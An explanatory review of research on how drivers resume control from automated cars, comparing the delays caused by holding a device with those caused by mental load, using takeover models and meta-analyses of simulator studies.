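# Mental load or a device in the hand: which better predicts how drivers take over from automated cars

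## What a takeover is and how tasks and performance are measured

Some cars can steer, brake and accelerate by themselves on certain roads, but they need a person to drive in situations they cannot handle. Researchers call the driver's return to manual control a takeover. Drivers who have used the automated period to do something else may take over late or clumsily.

Two drivers are on the same motorway, each in a car that is driving itself at 120 km/h. One is typing a message on a handheld phone, and the other is on a hands-free call. A crashed car blocks the lane ahead, and both cars sound the same alarm at the same moment. The first driver has to look up, put down the phone and reach for the wheel. The second has nothing to put down, but she is talking about her mother's hospital appointment and may not know whether the next lane is free. The question is which driver copes worse and, if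 it is the first, whether the cause is holding the phone or composing the message.

Whether a driver should be using a phone depends on the level of automation. The usual scale comes from SAE, an engineering society, and runs from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but drivers "must constantly supervise" it, according to the SAE (2022) chart. At Level 3, the car drives itself under limited conditions and the driver may do something else, but must drive when the car requests it. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, says the Level 3 driver must be available to take over. Typing a message therefore conflicts with the supervision required at Level 2, whereas Level 3 is partly meant to allow such activities, though local phone laws may not.

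The alarm in the example is a takeover request. SAE uses the term "request to intervene" for a notification that the driver should promptly begin or resume driving. A Level 2 car may give no such warning, leaving the driver to notice the trouble unaided. For this reason, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, included studies that measure takeover time from the request and studies that measure it from the critical event.

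### Fast takeovers and good ones

The time budget is the time between the request or event and the collision or system limit. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, reports that seven seconds is a common choice in experiments. At 120 km/h, a car covers about 233 metres in that time.

Takeover time is the part of the time budget the driver uses before acting, measured from the request or the event to the first braking, steering or button press. The international standard ISO 21959 ends the interval at the start of manual driving, but Liang and colleagues found that researchers interpret that phrase in two ways. Some stop timing when the driver physically re-engages, by putting hands on the wheel or pressing a button. Others wait for the first deliberate input, usually more than 2 degrees of steering or 10 per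 cent of brake pedal travel, but Cao, Zhou and colleagues, in *Towards standardized metrics for measuring takeover performance in conditionally automated driving* (2021), collected steering thresholds from 0.25 to 10 degrees. If timing stops when the hands reach the wheel, it includes the time a driver takes to put a phone down but leaves out much of the time taken to decide what to do.

A short takeover time can accompany a poor takeover, because drivers are sometimes quick when they are in trouble. Gold, Damböck and colleagues, in *Take over!* (2013), put 32 BMW employees in a simulator, gave them a visual search task on a tablet, and then sounded a request to take over because of an accident in their lane. Half had 5 seconds' warning and half had 7. Among the 28 drivers whose data the researchers kept, those with 5 seconds first braked after 2.06 seconds on average, and those with 7 seconds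 after 3.10. The faster group made fewer mirror and shoulder checks, and three of them came to needless full stops or swerved onto the hard shoulder. Their peak accelerations were also higher, averaging 6.81 m/s² against 5.67, though the difference was not statistically significant with groups this small. People who met the same accident after driving manually all along were much smoother than both groups, with average peaks of 2.89 and 1.78 m/s².

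Takeover time partly reflects how much time the car allows. A driver given more time uses some of it to look around, and can still have more left when they respond. For example, a driver who brakes 2 seconds into a 5-second budget has 3 seconds left, while one who brakes 3 seconds into a 7-second budget has 4. Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025) add in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* that a quick response may consist of slamming on the brakes, which forces the driver of the car behind to react.

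Hence the other measure, takeover quality, meaning how safe and controlled the driving is after the takeover. No single number captures it. Collisions are the obvious candidate, but only 7 of the 71 papers that Cao and colleagues reviewed counted them. More of the papers (17) report the smallest time to collision, the seconds until impact if both road users keep their present course and speed:

time to collision = distance to the obstacle ÷ speed at which the gap is closing

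A car travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stopped vehicle 60 metres away will hit it in 3 seconds if it keeps its speed and course. The lower this time falls during a takeover, the closer the car comes to crashing. Other researchers measure how harshly drivers brake and steer, or how much the car wanders within its lane.

A takeover can score well on one measure and badly on another. Braking as hard as possible, for example, keeps the time to collision long but is unpleasant, a conflict that Liang and colleagues discuss in their 2026 review. Small decisions in the analysis can also hide the worst cases. Radlmayr, Gold and colleagues, in *How Traffic Situations and Non-Driving Related Tasks Affect the Take-Over Quality* (2014), left collisions out of their average times to collision because a value of zero means a crash. Their averages therefore describe only drivers who did not crash,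 so comparing two tasks on that measure also requires the collision counts.

### What a task asks of the driver

A non-driving task is anything the driver does during automated driving that is not part of driving. Each such task makes some mix of demands. Visual demand is how far it takes the eyes off the road. Physical demand is what it asks of the hands, and here it helps to separate holding an object from operating it. A phone in a dashboard mount needs operating but no holding, whereas a phone pressed to the ear needs holding and hardly any operating. A task is hand-held if there is an object the driver must put down before steering, and hands-free if there isn't. Mental load, which many papers call cognitive demand, is how much working memory and deliberate thought the task uses. (Working memory is the small store in which people keep, say, a door code while walking to the door.)

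Everyday tasks combine these demands in varying amounts, so laboratories use standard tasks that mainly impose one of them. The most common choice for mental load is the n-back task. A person hears or sees a series of items and must recall the item from n steps earlier, or judge whether the current item matches it. *N-Back Task*, an entry in the HED Task Catalog, an online collection of psychological tests, describes the matching version and notes that difficulty rises with n.

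Suppose n is 2 and a recorded voice reads out 4, 7, 4, 1, 9, 1. The first two digits need no answer. When the driver hears the third digit, 4, the digit two steps back was also 4, so she says "four" in the recall version or reports a match in the matching version. For the next digit, 1, the recall answer is "seven", and there is no match. For 9 the answer is "four", again with no match, and for the final 1 it is "one", which is a match. Each new digit replaces the older of the two she has to remember, so she can't let her mind drift to the traffic at any point without losing her place.

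An n-back task done by ear and voice leaves the eyes and hands free. In *When Context Dominates*, Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) had 38 drivers do an auditory 2-back on some trials and hold an ordinary conversation on others. Other n-back tasks need the eyes and a hand. In the 2025 experiment by Liang and colleagues, drivers watched a blue box change position and pressed a button when it returned to where it had been n steps before. Because this task involves looking and pressing as well as memory, comparing it with no task would do little to isolate the effect of mental load. But the box and button stayed the same when n was set at 0, 1 and 2, so a difference between 0-back and 2-back would most likely come from the memory work.

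The Surrogate Reference Task, by contrast, keeps the eyes busy, needs some finger work and takes little thought. The person repeatedly finds and selects the one circle that differs from the others on a screen. Gold and colleagues used the task on their tablet and added a score graph to keep drivers motivated. Radlmayr and colleagues compared it with a 2-back, calling the Surrogate Reference Task an "eyes-off-road" task and the 2-back "mind-off-road".

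Researchers who want something closer to a phone call often use the 20 Questions Task, in which the driver tries to guess an animal by asking the experimenter yes-or-no questions. Others use real activities, which make the results easier to apply but harder to interpret. In *Is Take-over Time All That Matters?* (2016), for example, the drivers' tasks included writing an email.

| Task | Eyes off road | Holding | Operating | Mental load |
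|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-free call | little | none | none | depends on the talk |
| Call with phone at the ear | little | yes | little | depends on the talk |
| Texting on a held phone | much | yes | much | moderate |
| Video on a mounted screen | much | none | little | low to moderate |
| Spoken 2-back | little | none | none | high |
| On-screen 2-back with a button | much | none, if mounted | little | high |
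| Surrogate Reference Task, mounted | much | none | moderate | low |
| Surrogate Reference Task, held tablet | much | yes | moderate | low |
| 20 Questions by voice | little | none | none | moderate to high |

The grades are rough because they are based on what each task requires, which can vary within a task. Talking about a divorce, for example, can take more thought than talking about lunch. A driver whose task is graded "little" under the eyes may still not be looking at the road. In the experiment by Radlmayr and colleagues, the tasks switched off when the takeover request sounded, but in real driving a caller who has not heard the alarm will keep talking.

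### Why comparing "phone" with "no phone" settles little

Now put the texting driver in a simulator, put a second driver next door who is merely watching the road, and suppose the first takes over one second later. Where did the second go? He had to look up and find the hazard. He had to put the phone somewhere. His fingers were in the middle of a word, and so was his mind. If these effects simply added up, one could write

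delay from texting = visual + holding + operating + mental

and the experiment would have measured only the left-hand side. Any division of that second among the four terms fits the result equally well. It could be all holding. It could be all thought.

To measure the effect of one factor, researchers need to compare two conditions that differ in as little else as possible. Comparing a hand-held call with a hands-free call on the same subject mostly isolates the effect of holding the phone, while comparing a hands-free call with no call mostly isolates the effect of mental load. In Gold and colleagues' experiment, half of the drivers held the tablet, and for the other half it was in the centre console. They found no significant difference, but with 28 drivers spread over two time budgets, they were likely to detect only a large one. Wandtner's thesis used four simulator studies to compare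 tasks by how drivers received the material and how they had to respond.

Mental load is hard to isolate in an experiment. The 2-back in the experiment by Radlmayr and colleagues was meant to load only the mind, but drivers in both task groups also had to press a button whenever a small device on the neck vibrated, so that the researchers could gauge their mental load. The comparison between the groups is still fair because both had the button, but neither group represents drivers whose hands were idle. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) uses three non-driving tasks selected for the different mental and physical resources they require, but all three occupy the eyes, so none can show the effect of mental load alone.

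Pooling many experiments does not necessarily remove the problem. Zhang and colleagues found longer takeover times both with hand-held devices and with visual tasks, but a driver holding a device is usually also looking at its screen. In their 2026 review, Liang and colleagues give this kind of overlap as one reason it is difficult to isolate single influences on takeover time and compare them across studies.

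Adding the two delays together is also doubtful, because a driver can start working out what the traffic is doing while still feeling for somewhere to put the phone. The delays then overlap, and the total reflects only the longer one.

### The older argument about phones in manual driving

Phone use in ordinary cars has raised a similar dispute. Many laws forbid holding a phone at the wheel but permit hands-free calls, which makes most sense if the hand is the problem. The evidence on conversation mostly suggests it isn't. *Examining the impact of cell phone conversations on driving using meta-analytic techniques* (2006) pooled 23 studies and found that conversation clearly impaired driving, mainly by slowing reactions and much less by affecting lane keeping, with a similar pattern for hand-held and hands-free phones. A later and larger meta-analysis, *Does Talking on a Cell Phone, With a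 Passenger, or Dialing Affect Driving Performance?* (2018), covered 93 studies and 4,382 participants. It found that conversation on either kind of phone slowed reactions, made drivers worse at noticing things and increased collisions, and that talking to a passenger did much the same. Dialling, which occupies the hands and eyes, greatly impaired performance on many measures, but merely holding the phone during a conversation seemed to add little.

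That need not be true in a car that drives itself. Someone driving manually with a phone at her ear already has her eyes on the road, her other hand on the wheel and a foot near the pedal, and she can often brake without letting go of the phone. A Level 3 driver may have both hands round the device and his feet tucked under the seat, and he has to undo all of that within the time budget. In manual driving, a phone conversation competes continuously with the traffic for the driver's attention, while a driver who hears a takeover request can at least stop talking. But he has not had to follow the traffic as a manual driver does, so if his mind was elsewhere, he has more to catch up on.

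## How holding a device and thinking about something else could each delay a driver

Holding a phone and thinking about something else could each delay a driver, and whether those delays overlap depends on how much of a takeover the driver can do at the same time. In *What determines the take-over time?*, Zeeb, Buchner and Schrauf (2015) proposed a model in which the driver's hands and mind work simultaneously.

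### The steps of a takeover

The takeover begins when the driver looks away from the task and back at the road. The driver also moves their hands back to the wheel and their feet to the pedals until they are physically able to steer and brake, a state that Zeeb and colleagues call motor readiness. At the same time, the driver picks out what matters (a stopped car, a van in the next lane), uses it to understand what the traffic is doing, and chooses what to do before acting.

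The idea that hands and mind can work side by side comes from threaded cognition, a theory by Salvucci and Taatgen. They hold that people can pursue several goals at once without loss, provided the goals don't need the same mental, perceptual or bodily resource. Putting down a phone mostly needs the hands, and judging a gap in traffic mostly needs the eyes and some thought. If the two really do run in parallel, and the driver needs both before acting, the slower one sets the pace:

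takeover time = first look + the longer of (getting the hands ready, deciding) + final movement

To test the model, Zeeb and colleagues put drivers in a simulator and had them enter text and search the internet on a dashboard screen while their car followed an SUV along a motorway. After about 26 minutes, the SUV swerved round a broken-down car at the last moment. Other vehicles filled the lane to the left, so only braking could prevent a crash. The researchers grouped the 89 drivers by how they had looked around in the minute before. The longest spell without a glance at the road averaged 44 seconds among those who looked up least and 9 seconds among those who looked up most. All groups took equally long to touch the wheel, 1.14 seconds on average. But the drivers who had looked up least took 2.31 seconds to brake, and 45 per cent of them crashed. Those who had looked up most took 1.63 seconds,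 and 15 per cent crashed.

Zeeb and colleagues concluded that mental processes, not movements, determine takeover time. The experiment supports this only for drivers whose hands are nearly free, because everyone worked the screen with a rotary knob and had nothing to put down. The researchers expected that drivers holding a device would take longer to return their hands to the wheel, but left that to later work. Drivers also chose how often to look up, so the slow group may have been less careful in other ways.

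### An example with invented numbers

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a driver takes 1.3 seconds to get their hands to the wheel, or 2.3 seconds if they have to put down a phone first. In simple traffic, where there is one obvious thing to do, the driver decides in 1.0 second, or in 1.4 seconds under mental load. In complex traffic, with a choice of lanes and other cars to consider, deciding takes 2.0 seconds, or 2.8 seconds under load. The example starts timing after the first look and leaves out the final movement, because both take equally long for everyone.

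| | Neither | Phone to put down | Mental load | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple traffic: hands ready | 1.3 s | 2.3 s | 1.3 s | 2.3 s |
| Simple traffic: decision made | 1.0 s | 1.0 s | 1.4 s | 1.4 s |
| **Simple traffic: driver can act** | **1.3 s** | **2.3 s** | **1.4 s** | **2.3 s** |
| Complex traffic: hands ready | 1.3 s | 2.3 s | 1.3 s | 2.3 s |
| Complex traffic: decision made | 2.0 s | 2.0 s | 2.8 s | 2.8 s |
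| **Complex traffic: driver can act** | **2.0 s** | **2.3 s** | **2.8 s** | **2.8 s** |

In simple traffic, holding a phone delays the driver by 1.0 second and mental load by only 0.1. Mental load makes the driver take 0.4 seconds longer to decide, but for 0.3 of those seconds her hands would not have been ready anyway. In complex traffic, the phone delays the driver by 0.3 seconds and mental load by 0.8, because deciding now takes longer than getting the hands to the wheel. A driver without a phone would have his hands on the wheel 0.7 seconds before he had decided what to do, and a driver with a phone can use that time to put it down.

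Composing a message on a held phone imposes both burdens, as in the last column. In complex traffic, this delays the driver by 0.8 seconds, the same as mental load alone. Mounting the phone while the driver composes the same message would therefore not shorten the delay. In simple traffic, mounting it would cut the delay from 1.0 seconds to 0.1.

Real drivers' results would be less clear-cut because their times vary. Even in complex traffic, drivers will sometimes take longer to get their hands ready than to understand the situation, and the average delays would change gradually as traffic became more complex.

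### What the reversal depends on

The reversal happens only if complex traffic makes deciding slower than reaching for the wheel. Mental load need not slow decisions more in complex traffic than in simple traffic, though that helps. If load added 0.4 seconds to the decision in both kinds of traffic, it would delay the takeover by 0.4 seconds in complex traffic, still slightly more than the phone would. A more awkward object could cancel the reversal. A laptop that took 1.5 seconds to put down, for example, would delay the takeover by 0.8 seconds in complex traffic, as much as the load does.

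The driver must also start thinking about the road while still holding the phone, and some drivers don't. In *Why is steering not the same as braking?* (2017), Zeeb and colleagues gave drivers texts to read on a tablet. Of the 39 who were holding it when they had to steer, 12 put it aside before taking over. These 12 first looked at the road after 2.04 seconds on average, compared with 0.92 seconds for the 23 who put the tablet aside while taking over, so the tablet delayed their first look at the road as well as their hands.

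If the driver in the example spends x seconds on the phone before giving the road any thought, then in complex traffic he decides at x + 2.0 seconds and has his hands ready at 2.3, so the phone delays him by 0.3 seconds or x, whichever is larger. If x is 0.5, mental load still delays him more. If he finishes with the phone first, x is 1.0, and the phone delays him more than load does in any traffic. If a third of drivers did that and the rest thought about the road from the start while dealing with the phone, the phone would add about 0.5 seconds on average. Load would still add more on average, but the phone would delay that third of drivers more.

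Drivers may also grab the wheel as soon as they can and decide what to do afterwards. Mental load would then worsen the quality of the takeover without delaying it. This may have happened in *Is Take-over Time All That Matters?*, where drivers read the news or watched a video on a mounted screen. They got their hands to the wheel about as soon as drivers with no task, but then strayed 8 to 9 centimetres further from the middle of the lane in a side wind. However, the group with no task had only 11 members, and reading and watching occupy the eyes as well as the mind.

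The most serious problem with the example is that it gives the hands the same work in simple and complex traffic. A driver can brake with a phone still in one hand, but steering around an obstacle that way is harder, and complex situations often require steering. In their 2017 paper, Zeeb and colleagues expected a held tablet to disturb steering more than braking for this reason. If the simple takeover needs only the brake pedal, holding the phone might cause almost no delay there and a longer one in complex traffic, the opposite of what the table shows. So complexity can increase the delay from holding a device as well as the delay from thinking about something else, and the model alone is not enough to determine which increases more.

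### Sharing resources

The parallel steps also fit Wickens's multiple resource theory of 1984. As Zeeb and colleagues summarise it, people can do two tasks at once as long as the tasks do not require the same processing resources. Watching a video and watching the road both require the eyes. A spoken memory task leaves the eyes and hands free, but it competes with any part of the takeover that needs working memory, such as keeping track of a car in the mirror while checking the lane ahead. Whether a task does harm therefore depends on what the takeover requires. Holding a phone should interfere most with steering, while a demanding conversation should interfere most with making a complicated decision.

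Wickens's theory concerns doing two tasks at once, so at Level 3 a conversation should compete with the takeover only if the driver keeps talking after the alarm. At Level 2 the driver has to supervise the car, so a conversation competes with that task from the start.

A task might also help a driver take over. Young and Stanton (2002) proposed that a person's capacity for attention shrinks when there is little to do, so a driver without a task may be poorly prepared for an emergency. An experiment by Neubauer and colleagues, cited by Zeeb and colleagues, fits this theory. Phone use slowed braking in manual driving, but after automated driving, drivers with a phone reacted faster than those without. However, in Zeeb and colleagues' 2016 experiment, the drivers with no task, presumably the least stimulated, took over best. The length and dullness of the drive may explain the difference. If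 so, the "no task" condition is not a fixed baseline for measuring mental load, and a demanding task could look harmless when the comparison group is bored.

### Switching from one task to another

Switching to a new task takes time even when the old one has stopped completely. People are slower and make more mistakes just after a switch, even between tasks as simple as judging whether a digit is odd and judging whether a letter is a vowel. Rubinstein, Meyer and Evans (2001) explained this with two extra stages, added to the ordinary ones of identifying what is there, selecting a response and moving. The person has to change goals (from answering the email to driving the car) and then bring the rules of the new task to mind.

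In *Overall Effects of Non-Driving Related Activities' Characteristics on Takeover Performance*, Shi and Bengler (2022) applied this scheme to Level 3. They reason that a driver listening to music can watch the road and so complete some of the stages early, while a driver playing Tetris cannot. Mental load could also outlast the task that caused it, because the driver has to mentally disengage from it. Zeeb and colleagues (2017) cite research linking harder tasks to larger switching costs, so a difficult phone call could delay a driver even if they ended it the moment the alarm sounded.

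Shi and Bengler also draw on a finding by Spence, Nicholls and Driver (2001) that people respond more slowly when a signal reaches them through a different sense from the previous one. Because drivers nearly always have their eyes open, Shi and Bengler compared tasks by the mental resources they use rather than by sense. Tetris and driving both need visual and spatial memory and deliberate control, whereas listening to music needs memory for sounds. On this reasoning, music should delay a driver more than Tetris because it has less in common with driving. The two arguments therefore lead to opposite predictions for Tetris and music. When Shi and Bengler pooled existing experiments, tasks unlike driving lengthened takeovers, but far less than tasks the driver had to put away. This suggests that keeping the eyes free matters more than keeping the mind on something similar to driving.

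### Why braking may be automatic and choosing a lane is not

The delay from switching between tasks should affect every takeover to some extent. In *Effects of cognitive load on driving performance*, Engström, Markkula, Victor and colleagues (2017) proposed a more selective effect. Under their cognitive control hypothesis, mental load impairs only the parts of driving that need cognitive control, or deliberate mental effort, and leaves automatic actions unaffected. In the experiments they reviewed, mental load regularly impaired performance on unpractised or inherently variable tasks and sometimes improved it on well-practised ones.

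On this view, an action becomes automatic through long practice in which the same signal always calls for the same response. Engström, Markkula and colleagues (2018), in *Simulating the effect of cognitive load on braking responses*, contrast two signals that a driver can get from the car in front. Its brake lights are familiar, but they often come on when the driver behind need not brake, so responding to them takes some judgement. Looming is the rapid growth of an object's image as it gets closer, and a driver who sees a car looming fast nearly always has to brake. Even human infants and young monkeys shrink from looming shapes, so people already have some of this reaction before they learn to drive.

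For an object straight ahead, the looming rate is approximately

looming rate = object's width × closing speed ÷ distance²

The crashed car in the opening example is 1.8 metres wide, and the driver approaches it at 120 km/h. When the car is seven seconds away, at 233 metres, its image widens by about 0.06 degrees per second, which is hardly noticeable. When it is two seconds away, at 67 metres, its image widens by about 0.8 degrees per second, roughly twelve times as fast. A driver who responds only to this widening, called looming, will therefore respond late if the obstacle is far away when the trouble starts.

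This could explain why results vary so much in experiments on manual driving, where mental load delayed braking behind a slowing car by anything from 0.05 to 1.5 seconds. An earlier meta-analysis by Engström traced most of the variation to the time gap between the cars when the leader braked. From its fitted lines, load would add about 0.04 seconds at a one-second gap and 0.9 seconds at a three-second gap. Engström and colleagues explain that drivers without load can respond to the brake lights straight away, while loaded drivers have to wait until the car ahead visibly looms, which takes longer when the gap is long.

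They built this into a simulation in which evidence for braking builds up until it reaches a threshold of 1:

evidence gained per second = 174 × looming rate − 0.1 × brake light + deliberate control + random noise

The looming rate is in radians per second, and the brake light counts as 1 when it is on. Deliberate control adds 0.41 for a driver without load and nothing for a driver under load. With these values, the simulation reproduced the larger effect of load at longer gaps. But the researchers chose the values to fit those same results and simplified the original scenarios, so the fit shows only that the mechanism could produce the pattern. The brake light's fitted weight was slightly negative, so all of the unloaded driver's advantage in the fitted model comes from the control term.

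More direct support comes from experiments that removed other cues. Muttart and colleagues switched off the brake lights of the car ahead, and a hands-free phone task had no effect on drivers' braking when nothing else signalled that the car was braking. Baumann and colleagues hid an obstacle behind a bend. Mental load slowed the reactions of drivers who had passed a warning sign, apparently because they made less use of the sign, but not those of drivers who had no warning. Engström and colleagues knew of no study with realistic events in which load had slowed braking for unexpected looming.

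Engström and colleagues argue that one can judge whether a response should be automatic from the task itself and from how often people have practised it, and then test whether mental load affects the response. This is their reply to the objection that the hypothesis is circular because "automatic" only means "undisturbed by mental load". The method works well for clear cases but less well for takeovers, which mix old habits with new demands.

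Choosing a lane takes deliberate thought. The same stopped car may call for a move left, a move right or hard braking, depending on the traffic in the mirrors and how fast it is approaching. Because the right response varies, practice can't link it to the sight of the obstacle in the way it links braking to looming. In theory, then, mental load should matter most in complex situations. Goodridge, Gonçalves and colleagues make this argument in *The impact of N-back-induced mental workload and time budget on takeover performance*, after finding that a spoken 2-back had no consistent effect on braking for a slowing car. They suggest that load should impair drivers more in dense traffic or complicated lane changes, especially because drivers who have only been supervising have had little practice at changing lanes immediately after taking over.

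But few drivers have practised responding to a takeover request, and with a generous time budget the request comes well before the obstacle looms. A driver under mental load might then respond slowly to the request even when they only need to brake. If so, a longer time budget would reveal an effect of mental load that doesn't show in an emergency.

Steering back into lane is another difficult case for the hypothesis. Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, made a simulated car drift towards the edge of a bend without any alarm, while drivers on some trials listened for target letters and counted them. The drivers' response times depended on this memory load. Lane keeping is among the most practised driving skills, so the result seems to count against the hypothesis. But these drivers had to notice a machine's steering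 error instead of their own, and they took over by pulling a paddle behind the steering wheel, which isn't how people normally correct a drift. The hypothesis is therefore compatible with the result, but it would probably have been compatible with the opposite result too. To test it properly, researchers need to say beforehand which responses they count as automatic.

### Predictions that could tell the accounts apart

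The parallel model and the cognitive control hypothesis both predict that mental load does more harm in complex traffic, so that finding alone would not decide between them. They differ on why load does little harm in simple traffic. In the worked example, the loaded driver decides more slowly, but the delay is mostly hidden because her hands are still moving to the wheel. Researchers could expose it by having drivers keep their hands on the wheel and a foot by the brake from the start. Under the parallel model, load should then delay the response by the full 0.4 seconds in simple traffic, whereas it should still cause no delay if braking for a looming car is automatic, as the cognitive control hypothesis proposes.

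Another test would vary holding a device and mental load separately, in both simple and complex traffic. Under the parallel model, holding a device should add less delay as decisions get harder, and holding and load together should delay drivers less than the sum of their separate delays. Shi and Bengler, by contrast, assume that freeing the hands always prolongs a takeover. If drivers put the device away before doing anything else, the delay from holding it should be the same in any traffic and should add to the delay from load. The manoeuvre would have to stay the same throughout, since a change from braking to steering could otherwise be mistaken for an effect of traffic.

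A memory task could delay a driver because it competes with driving for the same mental resources, or because switching from the task to driving takes time. To test which, researchers could end the task at the takeover request for half the drivers and let it continue for the others. If competition causes the delay, it should disappear for drivers whose task has ended. If switching causes it, those drivers would still be delayed briefly, and for longer after a harder task.

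The predictions differ most when a spoken memory task is compared with an equally difficult on-screen one. If both tasks continue after the takeover request, multiple resource theory predicts that the on-screen task should do more harm, because drivers need their eyes for both the task and the road. If both tasks stop at the request, that conflict should no longer matter, and the spoken task should do more harm because drivers have to switch from listening to looking. In this second comparison, neither group should be able to see the road before the request. Otherwise, drivers doing the spoken task could follow the traffic while they listened, and their head start in understanding the situation would cancel the switching delay that the experiment was meant to measure.

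## What the meta-analyses of takeover studies found

Several teams have pooled the results of takeover experiments, and they largely agree about takeover time. Drivers who have to put something down take over clearly later, and those who have been looking at a task take over somewhat later. High mental load makes little or no difference on average. Holding a device therefore seems to predict takeover time better than mental load does, though how much a driver was thinking is harder to record than whether she was holding a tablet. Most experimenters have also timed takeovers without measuring how safe they were.

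### Holding a device in 129 studies

The largest of these analyses, by Zhang and colleagues, covers 129 studies with 4,556 participants, almost all of them in driving simulators. The studies reported 520 average takeover times, one for each condition. These ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72.

The simplest of the team's three methods compared two conditions from the same study. Such conditions usually share a simulator, an emergency and a time budget, so a difference between them probably comes from the task. Using a hand-held device added an average of 1.33 seconds to takeover time, almost as much as having a long time budget instead of a short one (1.35 seconds). A visual task without a hand-held device added 0.29 seconds compared with no task.

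The 1.33 seconds are the difference between doing a task on a held device and doing no task at all, according to Kusch and Frank (2023) in *Aufgabeneinflüsse auf die Übernahme aus hochautomatisierter Fahrt*, a German report on work tasks in automated cars. The figure therefore includes any delay from looking at the device and thinking about the task, as well as the time it takes to put the device down. Subtracting the 0.29 seconds for a hands-free visual task leaves about one second for holding the device, but this is a rough estimate because the two averages come from different sets of studies and the delays may overlap.

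Kusch and Frank also break down the hands-free tasks further. Tasks that used the eyes and fingers added 0.29 seconds, and tasks that used the eyes and ears added 0.40, so using the fingers does not seem to have added to the effect of looking. Listening tasks that took mental effort had no clear effect. Each average in this breakdown comes from only 4 to 17 studies, and a study with 20 drivers counts as much as one with 100.

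### Why holding matters and operating does not

The second method used all 520 averages. Zhang and colleagues coded each condition for 18 features and calculated how strongly each one correlated with takeover time. They recorded separately whether the driver held the device and whether the task needed hand movements such as typing or tapping.

Holding a device had a correlation of 0.30 with takeover time, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was 0.13 for a visual task, −0.01 for operating something by hand and −0.05 for high mental load. Even 0.30 is modest, because it means that holding a device accounts for about 9 per cent of the variation in takeover time between conditions. Takeovers averaged 3.61 seconds with a device in the hand and 2.54 seconds without.

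The "without" groups need some care. Zhang and colleagues counted drivers with no task as hands-free, as not operating anything and as having normal mental load. The group without high mental load thus mixes people who were watching a film with people who were doing nothing. But there were 143 conditions with no task, and they averaged 2.46 seconds, so one can take them out again. The 385 conditions without high mental load averaged 2.78 seconds, which gives, for those that did involve a task,

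(385 × 2.78 − 143 × 2.46) ÷ (385 − 143) = 2.97 seconds

The same calculation works for the other features.

| What the driver was doing | Conditions | Average takeover time |
|---|---|---|
| No task | 143 | 2.46 s |
| Task without a device in the hand | 228 | 2.59 s |
| Task with a device in the hand | 108 | 3.61 s |
| Task without operating by hand | 146 | 3.01 s |
| Task with operating by hand | 224 | 2.72 s |
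| Task that left the eyes free | 61 | 2.56 s |
| Visual task | 309 | 2.89 s |
| Task with normal mental load | 242 | 2.97 s |
| Task with high mental load | 128 | 2.60 s |

Drivers with a task but nothing in their hands took 0.13 seconds longer to take over than drivers with no task. Those holding a device took a full second longer than the drivers with empty hands and a task, which is close to the rough estimate from the first method. But drivers operating a device by typing or tapping took over slightly sooner than those with other tasks.

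The most likely explanation is that a driver tapping a mounted screen can move her hand straight to the wheel, while a driver with a tablet on his lap still has to put it somewhere. If so, the physical demand of a task matters mainly because of what is left in the driver's hands when he has to take over, and a fiddly game on a fixed screen may be less of a problem than a film on a handheld one.

The table does not show that thinking hard speeds up a takeover, however, because its rows compare different studies, and researchers did not choose their tasks and emergencies independently of each other. High mental load and operating something by hand both tended to go with more urgent situations, where drivers respond faster. Hand-held devices tended to go with less urgent situations and longer time budgets. None of these correlations with urgency exceeds 0.18 in size, but each biases the comparison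 toward the result in the table.

The distortion could be considerable because takeover time depends heavily on the time budget. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton, in which takeovers averaged 1.14 seconds with a 3-second budget and 3.04 seconds with a 7-second budget, or roughly half a second more for each extra second of budget. If the drivers holding devices had budgets even one second longer on average, that could explain about half of the gap in the table. Comparisons within studies still show a large delay, and they are less prone to this distortion because both groups usually had the same budget.

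### Estimating all the features together

To deal with such overlaps, Zhang and colleagues also fitted a mixed model, which estimates the effects of several features at once and allows some studies to have slower takeovers than others for reasons nobody recorded. The model predicts the natural logarithm of takeover time. Leaving out a few terms that are zero in the example below, it is

ln(takeover time) = 1.062 + 0.285 × Level 3 − 0.213 × audible request + 0.098 × visual task − 0.466 × high urgency + 0.231 × device in hand + 0.182 × other road users

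Each feature counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent. "Other road users" means the driver had to consider at least one of them when choosing what to do.

Consider a Level 3 driver who is watching a mounted screen when an audible request announces an urgent problem, with no other traffic to worry about. The first five terms add up to 0.766, and the exponential of 0.766 is 2.15, so the model predicts a takeover time of 2.15 seconds. If she is holding the screen, the total rises by 0.231. Because the model works with logarithms, this multiplies the takeover time by exp(0.231), or 1.26:

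2.15 × 1.26 = 2.71 seconds

Holding the device lengthens the driver's takeover time by 26 per cent, or 0.56 seconds. Allowing for sampling error, the published figures imply an increase of about 17 to 35 per cent.

The 0.56 seconds is compatible with the 1.33 seconds from the first method, because the 0.56 seconds applies to a driver who was already looking at a screen and in an urgent situation. If the situation is not urgent, the model predicts 3.11 seconds for a driver with no visual task and 4.32 seconds for one watching a held screen, a difference of 1.21 seconds.

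In this model, a visual task lengthens takeover time by about 10 per cent. Zhang and colleagues removed features that had no statistically significant effect, including operating something by hand and high mental load. The model does not fully control for the time budget, because it sorts situations into three levels of urgency and the highest covers every budget up to 8 seconds. In Eriksson and Stanton's review, takeover times nearly tripled as the budget rose from 3 to 7 seconds, a range that falls entirely within that level.

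### Other analyses of takeover time

Shi and Bengler restricted their meta-analysis to Level 3 and found the same order. They estimated a Cohen's d of 0.63 for tasks the driver had to put away, from 11 studies, and 0.33 for visual tasks compared with non-visual ones, from 9 studies. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual times vary. If takeover times have a standard deviation of one second, a d of 0.63 means a delay of 0.63 seconds.

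The gap between those two figures is uncertain. The test statistics that Shi and Bengler report imply a 95 per cent range of about 0.30 to 0.95 for having to put something away, and of 0.04 to 0.61 for a visual task. Both effects are probably real, but with so few studies, the effect of a visual task could be as large as that of putting something away.

Their smallest estimate, 0.10, is for the delay after tasks that use different mental resources from driving. Their results table labels it "similarity", which might suggest tasks that use the same resources.

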